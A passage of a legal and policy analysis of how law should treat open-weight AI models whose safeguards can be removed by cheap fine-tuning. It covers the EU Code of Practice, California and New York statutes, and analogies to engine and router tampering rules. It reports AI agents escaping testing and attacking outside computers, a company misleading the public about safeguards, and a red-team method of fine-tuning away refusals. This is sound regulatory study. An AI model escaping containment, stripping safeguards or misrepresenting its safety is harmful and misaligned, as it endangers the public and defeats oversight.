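Measure 5.1 of the chapter requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and names fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so robustness is compulsory. Developers should also take "the model's release and distribution strategy" into account, but the measure does not specify whether an open release should lower or raise the robustness required.

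The developer in the example release would argue that the state of the art lowers the requirement, because no defence for a finished model lasts long against a competent attacker. On this reading, "sufficiently robust" must mean as robust as an open release allows. Otherwise hardly any capable open-weight model could comply, although the Code plainly expects some to exist. It lists publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access, and it suggests withholding them "initially" rather than permanently. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on open-weight policy, notes that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open-weight models after release. The report says the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and informing downstream users of the risks.

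On the opposing view, the same difficulty of monitoring is a reason to demand more before release. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer screen requests or close accounts, so the safeguards inside the model have to be stronger.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses a method that could help to decide between these readings. It interprets a different part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for risk, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, proportionality, and the principle that a rule should be effective.

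The surrounding text favours the stricter reading, though the words "taking into account" fit either. The chapter lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The stated purpose of safety mitigations is to ensure that the risks are acceptable, so "sufficiently robust" most naturally means robust enough to do that. Under the recitals, signatories are also to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

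The Code requires effort proportionate to the risk, and open release can increase the risk, so proportionality does not excuse the developer of a dangerous model. It protects developers of less dangerous models, because weak refusals may be robust enough, even with public weights, if the worst likely misuse is modest. The strict reading therefore would not ban open release, and the Code's references to published weights would still apply in many cases.

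On the lenient reading, the developer in the example has a reasonable but uncertain case, because it could have filtered its data before training, and data filtering is the first mitigation that Measure 5.1 lists. On the strict reading, the developer fails, because giving up every other means of control does not excuse relying on a safeguard that an attacker can remove for a few dollars. The same safeguard might be sufficient for a closed model with good monitoring.

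### When the best defence is not enough

Now suppose the developer retrains the model on filtered data, adds the best available defence and hires outside testers. It has then used the state of the art, but under Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the chapter it still may not publish the weights unless it finds the remaining systemic risk acceptable.

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to say in advance how it will decide whether risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests, later gains in capability, and the possibility that people circumvent or deactivate the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add mitigations and reassess and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall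 the model or keep it off the market.

The invented figures used earlier for the Hand formula show how a developer can meet one requirement and fail the other. Without precautions, the probability of a disaster was 0.4%, and filtering reduced it to 0.1%. Suppose that the developer has set its limit at 0.15%, and that its safety margin consists of doubling every estimate:

| Option | Estimated probability | With safety margin | Within the 0.15% limit? |
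|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, unfiltered | 0.4% | 0.8% | No |
| Open release, best available filter | 0.1% | 0.2% | No |
| API with screening and filtered data | 0.02% | 0.04% | Yes |

The developer is not allowed to publish the weights, even if nobody could have filtered the data better, but it may offer the model through the API. A duty to use the state of the art depends on how the protection compares with other protection, whereas the acceptable-risk test depends on how much danger remains. Under that test, progress in tamper resistance helps only if it reduces the danger enough.

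Real assessments will be less precise, because the Code does not require percentages and a developer may describe a risk simply as "moderate". Even so, an open-weight developer cannot rely on how its model behaves at release. If the model refuses every question about viruses but gives expert help after 300 steps of fine-tuning, the developer has to judge the risk from the fine-tuned model.

The developer must explain its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, including why the risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example release, one such condition is that somebody fine-tunes the model for several hundred steps. Many people already do this to other models, so the developer could expect it within days. The justification is therefore a weak reason to publish, because it would probably fail soon after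 release.

If a new attack later undermines the justification, the developer must update the report but can no longer fix existing copies of the weights, so the safety margin has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Who decides what is acceptable

These rules resemble the strictest standard in *Kalkar*, because they treat a lack of adequate protection as a reason to stop. But under the Atomic Energy Act, a public authority decided how much risk to accept before anyone ran the reactor. Under the Code, the developer sets its own limit and decides whether to release the model.

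CSET sees some protection in the requirement to set the criteria beforehand, since a developer cannot quietly relax them as a launch date approaches. But the developer can still choose a lenient limit from the start. In the filter example, a limit of 0.25% would have allowed the open release. The developer would have to justify that limit to the AI Office, but the Code gives no figure to compare it with.

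Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms still depend partly on providers' own criteria, including those for what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. For tamper resistance, it could record the attack budget, the level of harm that counts as failure and how much ability the model can lose before an attack no longer counts. GovAI likewise finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

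The timing also works badly for open weights. A developer has to give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The chapter requires the interim version to explain why the developer went ahead, but not to describe the safeguards and their limitations in full. The Office might therefore not learn that a tamper defence is weak until three weeks after the weights became public. This delay matters less for a closed model, because the Office could still demand changes. For open weights, the full report should arrive early enough to be read before release.

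### Signatories and enforcement since August 2026

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Several signatories, including Amazon, publish model weights.

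The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories of the Code adhere to it. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

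Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, even though a request for information is not an accusation.

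The Commission has also talked about stronger measures. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This would be a weak threat for an open-weight model, because an order would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

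Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. The shortage may matter less for tamper resistance than for other risks, because the Office can download a published model and attack it without asking the developer for access, and the computing costs very little for small and medium-sized models. But it can do this only after release, when the result can lead to a fine or a warning but can no longer make the release decision safer.

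In September 2026 the Commission still presented the July 2025 text as the current Code. The drafting experts had recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. The AI Office can settle the meaning of "sufficiently robust" without waiting for a revision, because the chapter requires signatories to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance.

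### What the rules mean for Chinese developers

No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list in September 2026, although Chinese companies publish many of the most widely used open-weight models. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, whether or not they are on the list and wherever they are based. A Chinese developer with a systemic-risk model therefore has to mitigate the risk and show that its own approach works. As a starting point, it could offer the guidelines that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, but the Commission would probably compare those guidelines with the Code.

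*欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), mainly concerns a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Chinese model developers also did not sign. According to the article, developers that sign up and expand in Europe may run into Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of frontier models abroad, while those that stay out face higher compliance costs and lose influence over the rules. The article also warns that open release does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's rules.

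Tamper resistance makes the choice harder. A developer that follows the strict reading of Measure 5.1 may have to filter its training data or keep its most capable model behind an API. Keeping the weights private would remove much of the model's appeal to European customers, who can run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines without worrying that a foreign supplier will cut them off. Filtering would preserve that appeal, but the developer has to choose it before training.

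The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with little business in Europe. It has more influence over companies that want large European customers. 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. A customer like Siemens has good reason to avoid a supplier whose model the Commission might order off the market. Even after such an order, an attacker could still download the same weights from a server outside the EU.

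## Best-efforts duties: judging conduct instead of results

Someone may strip a model's safeguards within a week of release even if the developer used the best defences available. Whether the developer has then broken the law depends on the kind of duty it owed. A developer under a duty of result is in breach if it fails to achieve a stated outcome. Under a best-efforts duty, known as a duty of means in civil law systems, a court instead judges the developer's conduct and asks whether it tried properly.

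### Doctors, carriers and a brewery

The French jurist René Demogue drew this distinction in the 1920s. In *Mercier* (1936), France's highest civil court held that a doctor does not promise a cure, only conscientious and attentive care in line with established science. A carrier, by contrast, had to deliver its passengers unharmed. The classification largely decides who must prove what. A patient who stays ill must show that the doctor's care was poor, whereas an injured passenger only had to show the injury. The carrier was then liable unless it proved an outside cause it could not have resisted.

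The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, list four considerations for deciding whether a duty is one of best efforts or of result: how the contract expresses the obligation, its price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence performance. No contract links a developer to the victim of an attack, but the reasoning behind the last two considerations still applies. Outside testers have defeated most tamper defences, and strangers decide what happens to a downloaded copy, so a developer can't expect to keep a promise that the safeguards will survive. That favours a best-efforts duty. But the developer fully controls whether it runs a tamper test, reports the result honestly and keeps the weights private until the test is over. A law could reasonably make those steps duties of result and require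 only best efforts for the resistance itself.

Under American contract law, a promise to use "best efforts" can require a company to sacrifice profit. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1979), a brewer bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised to use its best efforts to keep sales high, because the seller would receive a royalty on every barrel. The brewer later cut its spending on the brand and let sales collapse. A federal appeals court held that the brewer did not have to bankrupt itself, but could not put its own profit ahead of everything else. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a tamper test to avoid delaying a launch by three weeks would have trouble showing that it had used its best efforts.

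### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack is weak evidence of carelessness if careful developers' safeguards fail almost as often as careless ones'. Suppose that half of all developers are careful. Within a year, attackers remove the safeguards from 95% of the careful developers' models and from all the careless developers' models. If a court knows only that a model's safeguards have failed, the probability that its developer was careless is

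(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 51%,

barely more than before the attack.

How easily the safeguards failed is much stronger evidence of carelessness than the fact that they failed. Suppose that half the models come from careless developers, and that a standard attack of 50 training steps defeats 80% of those models but only 10% of the careful developers' models. If a model fails this attack, the probability that its developer was careless is 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%. These figures are invented, but they show why a claimant under a best-efforts duty should test how easily the safeguards fail. Even a quick failure would not settle the case, because the developer may have reasonably relied on filtered training data instead, or the model may have had no dangerous abilities.

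### The hacked tax agency

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about data security. In July 2019, media reported that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data on more than six million people. One of those people claimed about €510 in compensation for the fear that somebody would misuse the data. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk.

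In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to manage the risk of a breach and does not assume they can eliminate it. It also lets them show that they complied, which would be pointless if every successful attack proved they had not.

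However, the court gave the agency the burden of proving that its security was appropriate. National judges have to examine the actual measures and how the organisation applied them, and cannot treat an expert report as always necessary or always enough. Even though criminals had caused the damage, the agency could avoid paying compensation only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that led to the damage.

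A law on tamper resistance could copy this arrangement. The claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness. But the developer holds the training records, the results of failed tests and the messages about the launch date, so it can prove care much more easily than a victim can prove carelessness.

The comparison with data security is imperfect because good data security often works for years, so a break-in at a careful organisation may be bad luck. A developer that relies on a defence added after training expects a competent attacker to defeat it. A court that followed C-340/21 would therefore have to ask whether the developer's measures were appropriate to the risk, including the risk that someone would remove them. If they were not, the developer's efforts to make them last would not help its case.

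### An order too vague to enforce

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the US Federal Trade Commission lost because it had ordered LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information without specifying what the company had to do. The order followed an incident in which a LabMD employee installed file-sharing software on a work computer and exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people.

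A federal appeals court threw out the order. The court assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful, but found that the order did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything in particular. If the commission later accused LabMD of violating the order, each side would call an expert with a different view of what was reasonable, and the judge could not fairly punish the company for choosing the wrong view.

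The ruling applies to orders and does not affect general standards of care. A court in a negligence case applies the word "reasonable" to past events, whereas an order exposes a company to penalties for its future conduct. A regulator could therefore enforce a general duty of care against a developer, but an order to "make the model reasonably tamper-resistant" would have the same defect as the order against LabMD. An order to run a specified fine-tuning attack before publishing any weights would avoid that defect.

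### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a best-efforts duty that covered tampering. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, sets out three duties that are important here:

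- Before training, the developer had to implement protections against "unsafe post-training modification" of the model and of the derivatives it controlled.
- Before release, it had to implement reasonable safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.
- It could not release the model at all if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable such a harm.

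The bill counted fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards as post-training modifications. The first duty would have done little for published weights, because a developer does not control downloaded copies. The other two duties were not limited in this way. A copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations still counted as a derivative of the original model, and the $20 attack described earlier uses far less compute than that. The original developer would therefore have had to consider, before release, what its model could do after an attacker retrained it.

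The June version of SB 1047 required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August Wiener replaced this with "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, justifies the change on the grounds that models can behave unexpectedly, developers cannot foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the usual standard in tort law. Under the amended bill, whether a developer had taken reasonable care depended partly on the quality of its safety protocol and how well it had investigated risks.

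This was a substantial concession for open weights. A developer that finds in testing that every defence fails can hardly assure anyone that its safeguards will hold, but it may still be able to show that it took care. However, the bill still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

Supporters argued that the duties were modest. According to the committee's analysis, they applied only to extremely expensive models, and the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so downloaded copies would not need a kill switch.

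Open-source critics objected most to holding developers responsible for changes other people make to their models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the bill would make developers pull back from open release. Universities and small companies would then suffer most, because they depend on models that others publish.

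The August amendments addressed part of this criticism. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties as a developer, and the $20 attacks fall far below that threshold. The original developer would have been responsible only for harm that its model caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gives the example of a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and says the developer would not be liable in that case.

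But these changes mostly protected the people who modify models. A company that published a model with dangerous knowledge was still responsible for what a cheap modification would release, so the critics were right about the burden. Whether that burden was excessive depends on the model. The bill might have prevented the open release of a model that could enable a critical harm, even if the developer had worked hard to safeguard it, but weak safeguards would not have prevented the release of a model that lacked that capability.

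Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He also thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

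### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central duty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches matters such as setting danger thresholds and applying mitigations, but the law does not specify which mitigations are good enough. According to the committee's analysis of the July 2025 version, the bill prescribed no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

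Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that a developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although only the Attorney General can sue. A developer whose framework promises that outside testers will fine-tune every model before its weights become public is therefore legally required to have those tests done, while one that promises only to train models to refuse dangerous requests has to do no more than that.

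New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger law. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an annual independent audit. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and copied California's framework requirements. Hochul had complained in a memorandum that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her complaint resembles the objection in *LabMD*, but lawmakers can also cure a duty's vagueness by adding detail instead of deleting it.

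| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Level of safeguards | Reasonable care | Set by the developer's own framework | Set by the developer's own framework |
| Release that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
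| Disclosure | Safety protocol and audit reports | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both surviving laws require developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on a new model and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Neither law requires developers to use outside evaluators, to attack their own models by fine-tuning, or to reach any level of tamper resistance. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

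SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the law covered the developer in the example release, the developer could lawfully publish the model with both its own test result and the much worse outside one. Publishing only the better result might break the law.

Many open-weight developers are outside both laws. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach that threshold, ten times as many as under the EU's presumption. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold. The framework duty also applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Someone who spends $20 on removing safeguards is not covered either, because California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier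 developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model.

New York's law leaves more room to expand developers' duties because it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including power to consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to report the results of tamper tests. Its power to require them to pass those tests is less clear, because the legislature had just removed the restriction on release.

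### Federal law in late 2026

Congress can override (pre-empt) state law, but it had not done so for these statutes by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists other federal attempts to override them, none of which is a statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore pre-empted.

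Bills in Congress vary in how much they would leave to the states. A House draft from June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. It would preserve generally applicable law, which should include negligence. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that more protective state laws also survive.

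Senate negotiators were discussing a standard closer to SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That wording describes a duty of means, because it concerns the design's goal rather than its success. The draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. For open weights, the power to block a release would be more useful than the design duty, because the government could use it while the developer still had the only copy of the weights.

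### Testing the model an attacker would make

A best-efforts duty needs some content, or each developer will supply its own. The clearest example of serious effort before an open release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, of which it uses about 5 billion for each token. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Instead of asking whether the models refused harmful requests, the researchers assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, and did it themselves:

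1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none.
2. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.
3. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a program has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

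The maliciously trained model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both subjects. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to it. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

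This testing is better evidence of care than a tamper-resistance score, because the decision to publish did not depend on the safeguards lasting. The researchers also had better training tools than most attackers would. But they tested only two kinds of danger, and a later attacker may have better methods or data. OpenAI also set the danger limit for its own model.

Comparing a new model with existing open models has another weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model may be 5% more capable than the best one already available, ten successive releases allow a 63% increase (1.05¹⁰ − 1), even though no single developer has made a significant difference. A best-efforts duty should therefore also require developers to assess the total danger.

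OpenAI's tests have probably not become normal practice. When the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-screening models, in October 2025, it relied on its earlier results because the new models had received no extra training in biology or hacking. That was sensible for small changes to a model it had already tested. Z.AI had outsiders evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but evaluating a model as released is no substitute for testing whether it withstands tampering. Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary for judging real-world risk, yet list them among the field's open technical problems. American law does not require such tests, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for fine-tuning in evaluations of the most advanced models.

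### Other signs of proper effort

Outside testers are useful only if they have the weights, enough time and the freedom to report what they find. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose how much access each tester had, whether the tester was independent and what constraints the developer had imposed. Those details would help a court tell whether the tester had really tested the model or only endorsed it.

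The developer should also record why it chose its defence, what alternatives it rejected and what it expected an attacker to do. A record made before release protects a careful developer from being judged in hindsight, though it can also show that a developer was careless. In the example release, the developer would need a written reason for publishing despite the outside result, because "we used the best defence available" would explain only its choice of defence.

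Staged access counts as effort only if the developer might change its plans based on what it finds. According to Casper and colleagues, the purpose of a staged release is to let the developer watch for unexpected uses and revise its safeguards while it still controls the model. A developer could show that it was serious by writing down in advance which findings would stop the release, since stages without such criteria may serve only as marketing.

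*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the American standards agency NIST, provides a public benchmark for much of this. NIST published it as a draft in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, measure it, and release the model only once they have managed the risk adequately. It also recommends a safety margin between the estimated risk and the risk the developer will accept, with a larger margin when risks are severe or uncertain. The risks of publishing a very capable model's weights are both severe and uncertain.

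Such guidance may influence courts. It is also relevant under SB 53, which requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards. But the guidance sets no attack budget or acceptable level of harm, so two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### Do these duties reward paperwork?

The main objection to best-efforts duties is that companies will produce paperwork instead of making their models safer. A judge can easily confirm that a company has a framework, a test report and a signed risk assessment, but will find it hard to assess the quality of the work behind them. Companies with larger legal departments may therefore look more careful, even if their safety work is no better.

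Employment law gives some support for this worry. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to infer from structures such as grievance procedures that an employer had treated people fairly, without examining whether those structures worked.

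The same criticism applies to the new state laws. The RAISE Act will let the regulator charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, but it sets no penalty for publishing a model with weak safeguards. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe the framework duty.

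One reply is that written promises give the authorities something to enforce. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents in which its experimental AI agents escaped from testing and attacked other organisations' computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the case does not concern open weights. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The complaint shows how a company's assurances can become evidence against it, but a company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse.

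A better reply is that open weights let outsiders check the developer's claims. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they could not directly observe what they had to assess. A court cannot easily see whether a grievance procedure is fair, but an expert can download a published model and repeat the developer's tamper test. If the developer reported that its safeguards withstood 5,000 steps and the expert removes them in 50 with the same data and settings, the developer's paperwork will not protect it. This check works only if the developer has to publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, which neither state law requires.

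The objection is therefore strong against laws that let developers define their own duties, and weaker against a law that names the tests and makes the developer prove that it ran them properly. But even under that law, a developer could run every test, find that a few hundred training steps turn its model into a capable assistant for making biological weapons, record the finding accurately, and publish the weights anyway without breaching its duty. To make that release unlawful, the duty has to cover the decision to publish as well as the work before it, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did.

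## How other laws measure resistance to tampering

A law that forbids releasing a model because its safeguards are too weak has to define "too weak". Other products raise a similar problem, because owners can alter what they buy and nobody can make alteration impossible. American lawmakers and agencies have written tests for engines, Wi-Fi routers, medicine bottles, opioid painkillers and pistols, and in each case they had to decide whom the product should resist and how much resistance was enough.

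### Engines: limits on time, tools and cost

An engine that meets emission limits when it leaves the factory may exceed them after someone adjusts it. The federal regulation 40 CFR 1068.50 therefore requires an engine to meet the emission limits at every setting in its "practically adjustable range". For mechanical adjustments, this range includes every setting that the person listed in the table could reach within the table's limits.

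| Engine power | Assumed tamperer | Tools | Time | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW (about 40 horsepower) | Typical user | Ordinary hand tools | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30–560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Hand tools and supplies on general sale, including online | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Any available | 60 minutes | No limit |

The limits on the cost of parts are in 2020 dollars and rise with inflation. They exclude the cost of labour and reusable tools, and the time limits exclude time spent shopping for parts.

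If a mechanic could reach and turn a sealed screw on a 100 kW engine in 45 minutes, using $50 of parts, the engine would have to meet the emission limits with the screw in every position. If the job took 90 minutes, the engine would have to meet the limits with the screw only in the position in which it was sealed.

Software settings count as adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change them with any available tools, including devices that alter the code, regardless of time or cost. A manufacturer can exclude settings from the adjustable range by protecting them with a password or encryption, but must also guard against the keys leaking.

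An adjustment does not count if it affects emissions only by making the engine run so badly that the operator would notice. TamperBench similarly discards attacks that ruin a model. The EPA can also buy engines to check the manufacturer's account. If it learns that people can reach a setting the manufacturer excluded, it can require the manufacturer to include that setting in a later model year.

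This regulation holds the manufacturer responsible for the most polluting version of an engine that a specified person could produce with a specified effort. It does not require the engine to be tamper-proof. The same approach to open weights would judge a developer on the most harmful version of its model that a specified attacker could produce, regardless of how the released version behaves.

The new limits bind manufacturers only from model year 2027, so there is little experience with them. The test in an older engine rule, available on FindLaw, was whether someone could normally reach a part with "ordinary tools", which left more room for dispute. Experience with tampering in general is discouraging. In 2020 the EPA estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, using parts and software that specialist companies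 sold for the purpose.

### Wi-Fi routers: a rule with no limit on effort

In the early 2010s, some Wi-Fi equipment interfered with airport weather radars, often because owners had illegally modified it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded in 2014 with 47 CFR 15.407(i). As published in the Federal Register (2014), the rule requires security features in all devices that use the 5 GHz band, so that "third parties are not able to reprogram the device" to transmit outside its approved limits.

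Read literally, the rule imposes a duty of result against every attacker, however skilled. In practice the FCC requires much less. The manufacturer chooses the method and must describe it in the application for approval. It meets the standard if that description satisfies the FCC, and the rule does not require anyone to attack the device.

The trouble was that manufacturers restricted more than the FCC said it had intended. Many owners replace a router's firmware, its built-in software, with open-source versions such as DD-WRT. In March 2015 the FCC issued guidance that asked applicants how they protected a device against "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". In November it said it had not meant to ban such firmware, but by then the manufacturer TP-Link had begun to block it, according to the digital-rights group EFF. EFF considers this bad for security as well as for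 choice, because manufacturers often neglect their firmware after the sale while open-source projects keep fixing theirs.

In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 because some of its routers had a setting that let users exceed the approved power. The setting violated an older rule, section 15.15(b), according to Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. To address the excessive lock on outside firmware, TP-Link also promised in the settlement to look for security methods that would permit such firmware while keeping the radio within its limits. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) called the promise novel, because no FCC rule required a router to accept outside software.

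A rule that tested only a model's resistance to tampering could cause the same problem, because a developer could pass by making the weights impossible to fine-tune for any purpose. But the FCC's solution is hard to apply to models. A router's radio can have its own low-level software, which the manufacturer can lock while leaving the rest open. A model's refusals and its useful skills are in the same weights, and nobody has found a reliable way to lock one without the other.

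### Medicine bottles: a panel of children and a panel of adults

Child-resistant packaging has the most carefully specified test of the five. The law requires a package that is significantly difficult for children under five to open but relatively easy for adults. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turned this into an experiment, which it sets out in *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015):

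1. A tester gives packages to two children aged between 42 and 51 months, in a place they know, and asks them to open them.
2. After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of any child who has not succeeded, without explaining how.
3. The tester tells the children that they may use their teeth, and they try for five more minutes.

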